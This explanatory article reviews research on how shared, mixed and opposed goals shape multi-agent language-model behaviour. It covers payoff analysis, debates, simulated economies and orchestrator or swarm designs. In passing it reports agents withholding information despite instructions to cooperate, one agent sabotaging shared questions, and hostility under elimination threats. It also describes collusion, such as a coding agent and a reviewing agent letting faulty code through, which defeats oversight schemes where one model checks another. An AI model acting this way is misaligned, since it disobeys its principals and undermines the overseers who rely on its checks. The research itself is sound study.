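# How collaborative, cooperative and competitive settings change the way AI agents pursue goals

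## The three settings and how they differ

An AI agent is a language model that pursues an assigned goal over many steps with tools, such as a code editor, an email account or a payment account. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents increasingly work beside other agents. Several may edit one codebase for the same company, or a buyer's agent may negotiate with a seller's. What an agent does to reach its goal depends partly on what the others do, and on whether they share that goal, have their own goals that mutual help would serve, or gain at its expense. Most of the terms for these differences come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on the choices of others. Researchers have recently begun to use language models as the players in the games this field studies, as the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

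### Where an agent's goal comes from

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant material from memory, reasons about both, and draws up a plan. It then picks an action from the plan, carries it out through a tool, and stores the result in memory before the next step. The planner is a function of three inputs, P(g, r, c), where g is the goal, r is the product of the reasoning and c is the context from memory. In practice the goal is text, such as a request to repair a failing test.

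A classical reinforcement learner, by contrast, adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, which defines its goal exactly. Developers can also train language-model agents with rewards. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which the model receives a goal in natural language, works through the task, and earns a reward at the end if it has succeeded. Training raises the expected reward over many such goals. Once deployed, the model ordinarily has no such number to maximise and works from the text in front of it and the habits it learned in training. Language-model agents "have no equivalent" to the classical learner's reward, according to *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026), which is true of deployment but too strong as a statement about how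 developers make agents.

The environment may still score agents on something other than what they were instructed to pursue. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a simulation with this mismatch. Ten copies of one model each held information that the others needed for their tasks. They were instructed to cooperate and to maximise the ten agents' total revenue. Each agent's own score, however, counted only revenue from the tasks it submitted itself, so sending information to another agent did not affect it. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the instruction-utility gap.

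Some models reasoned in market terms, although the simulation had no market and neither the instruction nor the score introduced one. In their private reasoning, OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and GPT-5-mini used words such as "leverage" and "trade" 27.1 and 14.1 times per 1,000 words, respectively, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models had the same instruction, so this habit most likely came from training. The agents could also see a board showing one another's revenues, which may have contributed. When the experimenters hid the board, other public messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier thoughts, o3 and GPT-5-mini both completed more tasks.

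Researchers have so far studied how firmly a goal in the prompt takes hold mostly in single agents. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that certain attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, encode the next sub-goal of a coding task such as writing a merge sort. The encoding is separate from the exact words of the code and can trigger the same sub-goal in a different programming language. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) covers behaviour as well as internal encoding. In its experiments, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, navigated grid worlds towards a target. The model's performance varied with the difficulty of the route and held steady when irrelevant features changed, but objects that merely resembled goals biased its path. An assigned goal does steer an agent, then, but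 other material in its context can pull it off course, and in multi-agent settings that material includes messages from other agents.

### Collaborative, cooperative and competitive

In a collaborative setting, the agents share one goal and work on a joint product. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that two agents who both want the same prize have opposed interests. To share a goal, they must rank every outcome identically, like teammates who win as a team or not at all. People seldom meet this standard, since even a loyal footballer may care who scores. A developer can come much closer by giving many agents exactly the same goal.

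In a cooperative setting, the agents have separate goals or principals, and each can do better if they help one another. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) lists agents likely to be in this position: a personal finance agent with access to someone's bank account, a procurement agent that negotiates supply contracts, and a customer-service agent that can offer refunds within company policy. A procurement agent and a supplier's agent, for example, both gain if they reach a deal.

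They also disagree about the price, and to that extent they compete. In a competitive setting, one agent's gain is wholly or partly another's loss, as when several bidders want the same contract. Most real interactions are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents can gain from helping each other but also have conflicting interests. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Framework* gives the example of two neighboring shop owners who both want a clean and inviting street, compete for customers, and may not care how the other arranges the shelves.

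Much of the literature uses "cooperative" for agents with shared goals, which by the definitions above are in a collaborative setting. *Multiagent Framework* defines "fully cooperative" agents as those with the same utility function, that is, the same numerical ranking of outcomes. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) likewise reserves the word for agents with a shared or aligned objective. In "cooperative game theory", the word means that players can make binding agreements, whatever their goals are.

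Experimenters also use these labels differently. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy of five small open-weight models that spend energy on every word they generate and earn it back by answering exam questions. Its two conditions differ by one sentence in the prompt. The "cooperative" condition tells agents to maximise the total energy of all agents combined, which makes it collaborative. The "competitive" condition tells each agent to maximise its own energy, which is closer to self-interest than to a contest because the instruction does not reward an agent for another's loss. The rules add some rivalry, since agents who solve the same job split the reward, but agents can also donate energy to one another, and one agent's earnings do not generally come out of another's.

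### Two agents and one test server

To see exactly how the settings differ, suppose two coding agents, A and B, need the same test server. Each can share it, by leaving room for the other's jobs, or grab it, by filling the queue with its own. If both share, each completes 3 units of useful work for its principal. If one grabs while the other shares, the grabber completes 5 and the sharer 0. If both grab, their jobs obstruct each other and each completes 1. Together, the agents complete 6, 5 and 2 units in the three cases.

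Suppose each agent maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's, where w is the weight it gives to the other agent's success. With w = 1, both agents maximise the total, which is a shared goal. With w = 0, each maximises only its own payoff. With w = −1, each maximises its lead over the other, which is a relative score. The payoffs are the same in all three cases, but the agents value them differently. The table gives the value of each outcome to A and then to B.

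| A's choice, B's choice | w = 1 (shared goal) | w = 0 (own score) | w = −1 (relative score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| share, share | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| grab, share | 5, 5 | 5, 0 | 5, −5 |
| share, grab | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | −5, 5 |
| grab, grab | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

With a shared goal, A does best by sharing, no matter what B does. The combined score is 6 rather than 5 if B shares, and 5 rather than 2 if B grabs. If A's goal is to maximize its own score, it does best by grabbing, which gets it 5 rather than 3 if B shares and 1 rather than 0 if B grabs. Grabbing is also best if A's goal is to maximize its score minus B's, since the difference is 5 rather than 0 if B shares and 0 rather than −5 if B grabs.

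A's best choice changes at two values of w. If B shares, A gets 3 + 3w by sharing and 5 by grabbing, so sharing is better when w > 2/3. If B grabs, A gets 5w by sharing and 1 + w by grabbing, so sharing is better when w > 1/4. Above w = 2/3, sharing is best whatever B does, and below w = 1/4, grabbing is. Each threshold is the amount A gives up by sharing divided by the amount B gains, which is 2/3 if B shares and 1/4 if B grabs.

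A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. When w = 1, the only equilibrium is for both agents to share, and when w = 0 or w = −1, it is for both to grab. When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by grabbing if the other shares and sharing if the other grabs. There are then two equilibria without randomness, one where A grabs and B shares, and one where they swap roles. Two copies of one model with the same instruction have no obvious way to decide which of them shares. If they randomise, the equilibrium at w = 1/2 is for each to share two-thirds of the time, so both grab in one round out of nine.

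The middle column is a social dilemma: each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. Each agent's best choice leads to a total of 2 when 6 was possible. Hammond and colleagues offer a homely case, an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a convenience to its user, and if everyone has one nobody can book a table. On the server the dilemma does not require complete selfishness. Both agents value mutual sharing at 3 + 3w and mutual grabbing at 1 + w, and the former is larger for every w above −1. Anywhere between −1 and 1/4, then, the agents end up with an outcome that both of them rank below one they could have had. (The table describes a single meeting; agents that meet repeatedly may have reason to hold back.)

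At w = −1, the agents no longer face a dilemma. Mutual sharing and mutual grabbing are both worth 0 to them, so they gain nothing by agreeing to share. Their principals still lose 2 units of work each when both agents grab.

The server with w = 0 is a cooperative setting because each agent gets 3 instead of 1 if they help each other. It is also partly competitive because a grabber gains 2 while the sharer loses 3. Hao and colleagues describe such mixtures with a similar formula, α times an agent's private payoff plus 1 − α times a team payoff. If the team payoff is the sum of both agents' payoffs, their formula reduces to the agent's own payoff plus 1 − α times the other's, so w = 1 − α. Because their α runs from 0 to 1, the formula excludes negative weights, which they treat separately as competition.

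Developers don't set w directly. The instruction and the score may imply different values, and the agent's behaviour may fit neither. In the simulation by Yadav and colleagues, the instruction implied w = 1 and the score implied w = 0. Sending information did not lower the sender's own score, so the threshold was zero and any positive w should have been enough to make an agent share. Yadav and colleagues therefore insist that even a selfish agent has no reason to refuse in their task, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma (the standard name for a game with the structure of the middle column). Several models still withheld information. Yadav and colleagues think this suggests competitive objectives, which would mean a negative w. The talk of bargaining chips allows a milder reading, in which the agent cares only about its own score and wrongly expects to get something in return for what it withholds.

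A Nash equilibrium is also a poor forecast of what language models will do, though the evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the literature as showing that models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that call for coordination, roughly the reverse of what the theory would suggest. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports cooperation in two games with partly opposed interests, one about network resources and one in which firms choose how much to produce. By contrast, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently take the selfish option in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without explicit reasoning. Different set-ups probably explain part of the disagreement, since the prompts in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* covered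 many rounds, and that paper cautions that its results depend on the prompt and the exact model. The LessWrong post *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* raises a further weakness of such simple games: models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and a stylised game looks very little like the work that agents do in deployment.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

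Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives match. When agents fail to cooperate, the failure is miscoordination if they have the same objective and conflict if they have mixed motives. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want.

In collaborative settings, agents can fail to coordinate even though they share a goal. On the server with w = 1, neither agent has any reason to grab. But suppose that sharing means one agent runs its tests in even hours and the other in odd hours. Either assignment works, but if both agents pick the even hours, their jobs clash. Hammond and colleagues produced a similar failure in a driving simulation. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which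 they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning. The experimenters built in the incompatible habits and the model is old, so the results illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

Cooperative settings, and mixed-motive ones generally, can lead to conflict. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly as any outcome that the agents could have replaced with one that is better for at least one of them and worse for none. War and overfishing are both examples. On the server with w = 0, only mutual grabbing fits this definition. When one agent grabs and the other shares, the result is unequal and the total is one unit below the best possible, but no alternative helps the sharer without leaving the grabber worse off, so one agent can exploit another without conflict in this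 sense.

Their scheme has no entry for agents that have wholly opposed objectives but that people would like to cooperate, because no such agent can gain unless another loses. A designer might create this problem anyway, as in the server example with w = −1. The principals' interests there are only partly opposed, and both would prefer 3 units of work to 1. If someone instructs each agent to outperform the other, the agents' objectives become wholly opposed and the principals bear the loss.

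Competitive settings give agents a reason to collude. Suppose the server's owner sells access and relies on A and B to bid against each other. If the two agents take turns at the lowest price, they are again sharing the server, but now the owner loses money. Whether sharing counts as cooperation or collusion depends on how it affects third parties such as the owner. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems may collude without intending to or exchanging recognisable messages, since pricing programs can learn separately that high prices are profitable. Agents that aren't rivals can also collude. If a coding agent and a reviewing agent both have the goal of getting code accepted, they can achieve it by letting faulty code through. Several proposals for making AI safer rely on one model to check or challenge another, and these proposals fail if the two models cooperate.

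Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion stem from the agents' objectives, and greater ability may make the outcome worse. The withholding of information in the simulation by Yadav and colleagues does not fit neatly into either category. The agents were instructed to pursue a shared goal, so their failure looks like miscoordination, but they could communicate freely and had a public directory of who held what information. The o3 agents also had the skill to do the work, since groups of them completed 95% of the achievable tasks when the system automatically sent every piece of information an agent requested, compared with 17% when they handled requests themselves.

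## What changes when only the setting is changed

The cleanest way to see how a setting affects agents is to keep the models and the task fixed and change one thing, such as the goal, the number of rounds or the choice of opponents. This is hard because a new setting usually needs a new prompt, which may add advice, threats or information as well as changing the incentive.

### One sentence in the objective

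The simulated economy of Hansen and colleagues is close to a clean test of the setting's effect, because its two conditions differ only in whether the prompt tells each agent to maximise its own energy or the total. Each run has 30 rounds, with 12 exam questions per round worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy depending on their difficulty. The agents first recommend actions to one another, and then each privately chooses whether to attempt a question, donate energy or sit idle. Every call to a model uses 0.015 × T × √S units, where T is the number of tokens (word fragments) it generates and S is its size in billions of parameters, so a model with 9 billion parameters uses one and a half times as much energy per token as one with 4 billion. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some. Each condition had five runs, and both used the same questions.

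Agents that were maximising their own energy never donated. When the goal was total energy, Gemma4-E4B, one of the three small models, donated in 29% of its actions, and three of the other four models also donated. Almost all donations went to the two largest models, which ran out of energy in every run under either instruction. The donations kept Qwen3-8B active for an average of 19.2 rounds instead of 14.0, and Qwen3.5-9B for 10.4 instead of 5.2. Donating also caused some donors to shut down, Gemma4-E4B in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one, whereas no small model shut down when agents maximised their own energy.

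This generosity probably worked against the stated goal. Qwen3.5-9B received 31 donations over the five runs but earned only 0.36 units for every unit it spent. At that average rate, reviving it reduced the total the agents were supposed to maximise. Hansen and colleagues interpret the donations as an attempt to preserve the group's ability to earn. If so, the agents adopted the shared goal but misjudged how to serve it, perhaps because the prompt also stressed staying active.

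The same sentence had much less effect when no agent needed donations. In a variant where all models paid the same price per token, no agent shut down and none donated under either instruction. The agents also duplicated one another's work about equally often, with 19.2 clashes over the same question per run when each pursued its own energy and 20.0 when they pursued the total. The main experiment had 12.8 and 8.6 clashes, but agents that were donating or shut down could not clash with anyone, so the lower figure under the shared goal may not reflect better coordination. Removing the round of recommendations had a larger effect, raising clashes to about 21 under both instructions.

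With the shared goal, the three small models also attempted more of the hard questions, by 4, 18 and 7 percentage points across all the variants, while the two large ones attempted fewer, by 8 and 7 points. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt seems less harmful when the rest of the group can make up for it.

Open sabotage was rare. In another variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times, and only when it was maximising its own energy. Sabotage used up the agent's turn and earned it nothing, so a self-interested agent had little reason to try it. Self-interested agents were more likely to use the recommendations to their advantage, for example by sending several others to the same question while avoiding it.

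### More rounds, and a prompt with advice

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* varies how far ahead agents look. Its agents, built on Google's Gemini Pro, play without talking to each other. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each pays its bid and receives capacity in proportion to it. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and each gets a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares for less, and each has a payoff of 0.9.

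The experimenters tried several prompts. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over all rounds changed their bids slowly and cautiously, and where the bids went depended on the agents' random first moves. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, play became unstable and varied with the model.

A further prompt did produce cooperation. In three successive trials of ten rounds each, the agents lowered their bids until they reached roughly the best joint outcome. In one exchange, an agent bid 0.1 against the other's 0.2, noted that its payoff had still risen to 0.566, and stayed at 0.1 to invite the other to match it. The paper attributes such results to the longer horizon and to telling the agents that the game was not zero-sum. But the prompt also explained that all the agents would gain by lowering their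 bids together, and it advised them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. The trials therefore show that Gemini Pro can carry out a cooperative strategy, but are much weaker evidence that it would find one unaided.

The paper also offers a model of the agents' reasoning, which it derives from their written reasoning and their moves. With two agents, each acts as if it were maximising

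V = own payoff + θ × (estimate of the other's payoff) − (γ/2) × (own action − other's action)².

The weight θ has the same role as w in the test server example. The last term is new. It discourages an agent from departing from what the other is doing, and γ sets how strongly. Since agents cannot see each other's payoffs, each assumes that the other's payoffs are similar to its own.

In the second game, two firms choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and the first earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could get about 31.6 by raising its output to 5.625. If γ is zero, the first firm's best choice satisfies 15 − 2x₁ − x₂ = θx₂, so an observer can work out θ from the quantities. Both agents began at 5, which implies θ = 0. Agent 1 then dropped to 4, which implies θ = 0.4, and agent 2 followed. By the fifth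 round both were producing 3.75, which implies θ = 1, the same as a shared goal. When the experimenters made the opponent raise its output to 5.625, the agent retaliated by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 once the opponent had backed down. Cooperation faded near the end of the game, and in the last round the agent played its best reply.

According to the paper, θ is the product of three factors: whether the agent can see the others' individual actions, the fraction of the game still to come, and a penalty that grows when the opponent takes more than its cooperative share. This helps describe what the agents seem to respond to, but it fits the data poorly. In the fifth round of a ten-round game, the second factor alone would limit θ to at most 0.6, but the fitted value was 1. Each move also provides only one number for estimating two weights. For the round in which the opponent backed down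 to 2.5, the paper reports θ = 1 and γ = 0, but its own equation gives θ = 2 when γ = 0.

Two of the findings do not depend on the formula. Agents in larger groups cooperated when they could see each individual action but behaved erratically when they saw only the sum of the actions, even though the sum was enough to calculate their payoffs. When one firm valued production much more than the other, the agents switched abruptly from cooperation to selfish play.

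Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried, in *Shall We Team Up*, to keep advice out of the prompt altogether. They wanted to know whether agents with competing goals would begin to cooperate on their own, so they avoided telling the agents that they could cooperate and left out giveaway terms such as "price war". The agents ran mainly on a March 2023 version of GPT-4. In the first of three games, 24 players each picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won a dollar. The experimenters ran each setting 15 times, with zero to three rounds of group discussion. The more the players talked, the closer together their numbers were. Players prompted to cooperate all picked the same number after one round of discussion, while the choices of players prompted to be selfish stayed far apart.

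However, this game was less competitive than it looks, because players who tied for first place each received the full dollar. If all 24 chose the same number, each of them won a dollar.

In the second game, two firms with a real conflict of interest set prices over hundreds of rounds. The equilibrium price was 6, and a price of 8 would have maximised their joint profit. The firms settled at about 7 without communication and came close to 8 with it. In the third game, 100 agents fled a room with three exits. After 50 rounds, an average of 100.0 had escaped if they could talk, 99.8 if they could not, and 99.0 if they could talk but had selfish personas. With five runs per setting, these differences are too small to support much of a conclusion about cooperation.

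### Rivals and teammates

Two experiments on competition seem to have conflicting results. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, found that competition made agents hostile and their work worse. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, found that competition between groups helped sustain cooperation.

Ma and colleagues used multi-agent debate, in which models answer the same question over several rounds and read one another's earlier answers. The debaters were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In the competitive version, the researchers told each model that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser "will be removed from the platform", but also told it to put the task first. A third version added a neutral judge, which scored the answers and gave advice after every round. The tasks were search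 questions with a correct answer, research proposals and short persuasive essays.

Another language model rated the debaters' language for flattery, inflammatory tone, exaggeration and attacks on opponents, and the hostility score is the average of the four. Each cell in the table gives the results for ordinary debate, the contest, and the contest with a judge, in that order.

| Task | Accuracy or factuality | Hostility score | Debates drifting off topic |
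|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0.24, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.19, 0.08 | 15%, 30%, 0% |
| Research proposals | 0.28, 0.10, 0.21 | 0.25, 1.15, 0.55 | 25%, 17%, 5% |
| Persuasive essays | 0.50, 0.26, 0.36 | 0.27, 1.18, 0.71 | 15%, 81%, 9% |

The contest cut factuality by about half or more on the two open-ended tasks, but it lowered accuracy on the search questions only from 0.24 to 0.20. The judge made debates on the search questions much more civil but halved their accuracy, so hostile language is not a reliable sign of wrong answers. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

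The competitive prompt introduced a single winner, an evaluator and a threat of removal together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the damage. Agents in Hansen and colleagues' economy also faced shutdown, yet some gave away energy to keep others running, which suggests that the threat alone is not enough. Any number of agents could survive in that economy, whereas in the debate one agent's survival required the others to lose. The models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

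Tonini and Galke had six copies of one model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the test server example. They called the two moves "action a" and "action b" in the prompt to avoid hinting at which was the friendly one. In the first condition, every agent played every other and tried to maximise its own score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the higher team score, and agents played only against the other team. In the third, agents played both teammates and rivals, and aimed for a high personal score as well as a high team score. They ran each condition five times for each of three open-weight models. The table shows how often the agents chose to share.

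| Model | Own score, no teams | Teams, rivals only | Teams, teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito 14B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Rivalry between teams did not by itself increase cooperation in Qwen3, and it made Phi-4 less cooperative. Both models cooperated more only in the third condition, and mostly with teammates. Tonini and Galke conclude that an outside enemy pressures a group to cooperate, as a theory about human evolution proposes.

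The shared team score is a simpler explanation. In the third condition, six of the 15 matches were between teammates, whose points counted towards the same score. An agent that cares about that score has w = 1 in a match with a teammate, so sharing is its best move whether or not another team exists. To show that the rival team matters, the experiment would need a condition in which teammates share a score but have no rival.

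The first round of a match is harder to explain this way, because agents did not yet know whom they were facing. Qwen3 and Phi-4 still shared more often in those rounds, 39% and 43% of the time, compared with 27% and 29% in the condition without teams. But an unknown opponent had a two-in-five chance of being a teammate. An agent that gives teammates' points full weight and ignores rivals' points should therefore value a stranger's points at 0.4 of its own, which is in the middle range of the server example, where sharing is sometimes the best move. If it wanted rivals to do badly as much as it wanted teammates to do well, the average weight would be −0.2 and it should always grab. The opening moves therefore fit concern for teammates better than rivalry, although the estimates are imprecise and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

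On this reading, the two experiments largely agree. Agents helped those whose success counted as their own and treated rivals worse, and Phi-4 was least cooperative when it met only rivals. Cogito was the exception and cooperated most with rivals. It also did worst when the experimenters quizzed the models about the rules and the state of the game, and Tonini and Galke suspect that it was following a habit more than a strategy. However, Ma and colleagues assessed the quality of written answers and did not put agents in teams, while Tonini and Galke counted moves in a game where agents produced nothing.

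### Drifting into agreement

*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* claims that two conversational agents with opposed goals tend to drift into an agreement that satisfies neither. It attributes this to prompts, which state an intention but give the agents no way to notice and correct a conversation that is going badly for them.

The paper takes this claim from earlier simulations by Chuang and colleagues, but its own results only partly support it. It simulated 60,425 visits to a financial company's website, where a chatbot tried to persuade a visitor, played by another language model, to contact an adviser. The visitor's prompt gave it one of six personas and asked for realistic resistance. Against an ordinary chatbot, young, task-focused visitors and sceptics worried about fees almost never agreed (0.6% and 1.0% of visits), while the other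 four personas agreed in 90% or more. These figures exclude visitors who said yes while still reporting high resistance, so the agreements were not merely polite. When the two sides had opposed goals, the result was either firm refusal or success for one side, depending on a few lines in the visitor's prompt.

The paper's remedy, a controller that chooses the chatbot's approach and monitors the visitor's resistance, raised the overall contact rate from 46% to 78%. Part of that gain may be an artifact of the experiment's design, because the controller also restricted the range of resistance scores the visitor could report, and a contact counted as a success only if the final score was low.

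These visitors had less reason to fight than the debaters of Ma and colleagues, who faced elimination. The visitors' prompt described a personality, and nothing happened to them if they gave way. After each debate, Ma and colleagues gave every model two questionnaires, one saying that it had won and the other that it had lost, whatever the real result. All four models praised their opponents in more than 90% of cases when told that they had lost. Three of them were just as generous when told that they had won, but Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised its opponents in about 60% of cases. The other three models' hostility during the debates seems to have come mostly from the contest.

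### How much depends on the model

Different models can react to the same setting in opposite ways. In the number game of Wu and colleagues, GPT-4's choices steadily converged with discussion. Claude 3 Sonnet's choices converged after one round of discussion but then spread out again. The players had agreed on general strategies without naming a number, so some chose 33 and others chose 66. In a larger debate with ten models, Ma and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 Pro the most competitive and ChatGPT-4o the least. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the debates, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

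Changing the model can also have a larger effect than changing the setting. In Tonini and Galke's tournaments, Qwen3 cooperated 10 percentage points more in mixed play with teams than in individual play. Within individual play, Cogito cooperated 28 points more than Qwen3. The same pattern appears in Hansen and colleagues' simulated economy. When each agent pursued its own energy, hard questions made up 58% of Gemma4-E4B's attempts and 16% of Qwen3.5-9B's. Giving the agents a shared goal changed each model's share by at most 18 points and did not change the models' ranking.

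## Dividing one task among many agents

When agents share one goal, none of them gains by holding back, but they still have to decide who does what and combine their results. Developers usually either put one agent in charge of the others or let the agents organise themselves as equals.

### Orchestrators and swarms

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and assigns them to other agents, called subagents. Suppose a principal asks whether one company should buy another. The orchestrator decides that it needs recent regulatory news, the companies' official filings and an assessment of how a merger would affect operations. It writes a prompt for each part. Each subagent works on its part with its own tools and its own context (the text a model takes as input), then reports back. The orchestrator checks the reports, may ask for more work, and combines the results into one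 answer.

A subagent's goal is therefore whatever the orchestrator wrote in the prompt. If the principal cares mostly about the price and the orchestrator leaves that out, the subagents may have no way of knowing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this kind of loss a coordination tax. A single agent keeps the whole history of a task in one place, while a team has to compress it into messages, but a team can work on several parts at once. Qi and colleagues add that one agent struggles to hold the instructions and material for every kind of work in a large task.

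A swarm is a group of agents, often copies of one model, that coordinate without a fixed hierarchy. They typically start with the same prompt and post their plans and findings on a shared forum. If they are writing software, they also keep the code in a shared repository. An agent makes its changes on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main version. If another agent has changed the same lines in the meantime, the two versions conflict and one of the agents has to reconcile them. Nobody assigns the parts, so the agents divide the work only if they read the forum and choose different tasks.

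### Tasks that split and tasks that do not

Kim and colleagues tested five arrangements on the same tasks. In the simplest, a single agent did everything. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator and subagents, while decentralised teams were peers who debated until they reached a consensus. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but let the subagents talk to one another. The experimenters kept the prompts, tools and total amount of computation the same, so each member of a team could use less computation than an agent working alone. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

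The table shows the success rate of a single agent, averaged over the models, and the relative change in that rate when several agents did the task.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information across websites | 0.318 | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 0.629 | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 0.522 | −15% | −3% |
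| Command-line work | 0.344 | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 0.568 | −70% | −50% |

Across all tasks and arrangements, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. Debating peers did somewhat better than orchestrated teams at the office tasks (+6%) and at finding information (+9%), but their performance also fell sharply in Minecraft (−42%).

Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the messages used up budget that the team needed for reasoning. On a question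 about a merger, by contrast, a single agent worked through the sources one at a time and covered none in much depth. A team could assign the news, the filings and the operational effects to different agents, because none of them had to wait for another's findings.

On the finance task, independent agents that never exchanged messages improved on the single agent by 57%, and adding an orchestrator raised the improvement to 81%. Most of the gain therefore came from covering more of the task at once, which did not require communication.

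Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, since there is less room for improvement and the coordination overhead stays the same. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistics behind it are fragile. The rule depends on a regression term that combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, and this term is no longer significant when they account for the similarity of results within a benchmark. Success rates are still significantly higher where a single agent does well. The 45% figure also comes from dividing one estimated coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The rule did match the results for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark in bug-fixing and command-line work, though each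 pair had only 20 test tasks.

Dependence between steps seems to explain the Minecraft results better than the rule does. Single agents did even better at the office tasks than in Minecraft, so the rule predicts at least as much harm there, but orchestrated teams lost only 1% on the office tasks.

Having an orchestrator check the work reduced some mistakes. Agents working alone overlooked something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Hybrid teams, which had more complicated communication rules, made other mistakes, such as misreading messages and clashing over who was doing what. These occurred in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for centralised teams.

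The paper also claims that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the agents' token use. Failure rates differed much less. In the paper's overall averages, independent agents failed at 63% of tasks, centralised teams at 54% and single agents at 53%.

The paper's account of token use is inconsistent. It reports that all the arrangements had the same total token budget, but also that single agents had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams. These statements cannot both be right, because single agents and centralised teams had almost equal success rates. The number of turns is easier to interpret. A single agent took 7 turns on average, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44.

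The choice of model for each role also mattered. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company in centralised teams, the teams found information more reliably with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator than the other way round, so at least for that task, the quality of the subagents' work mattered more than how well the orchestrator divided it.

### Searching for software vulnerabilities

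Searching code for security flaws is easy to divide, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the others' searches. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment that compared two ways of dividing the search, using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. In the standard method, each agent searches an assigned section of code without communicating with the others. For the alternative, Anthropic gave a swarm of 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was valid and new.

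The swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability for the swarm and 310,000 for the independent agents. But roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability, according to Anthropic.

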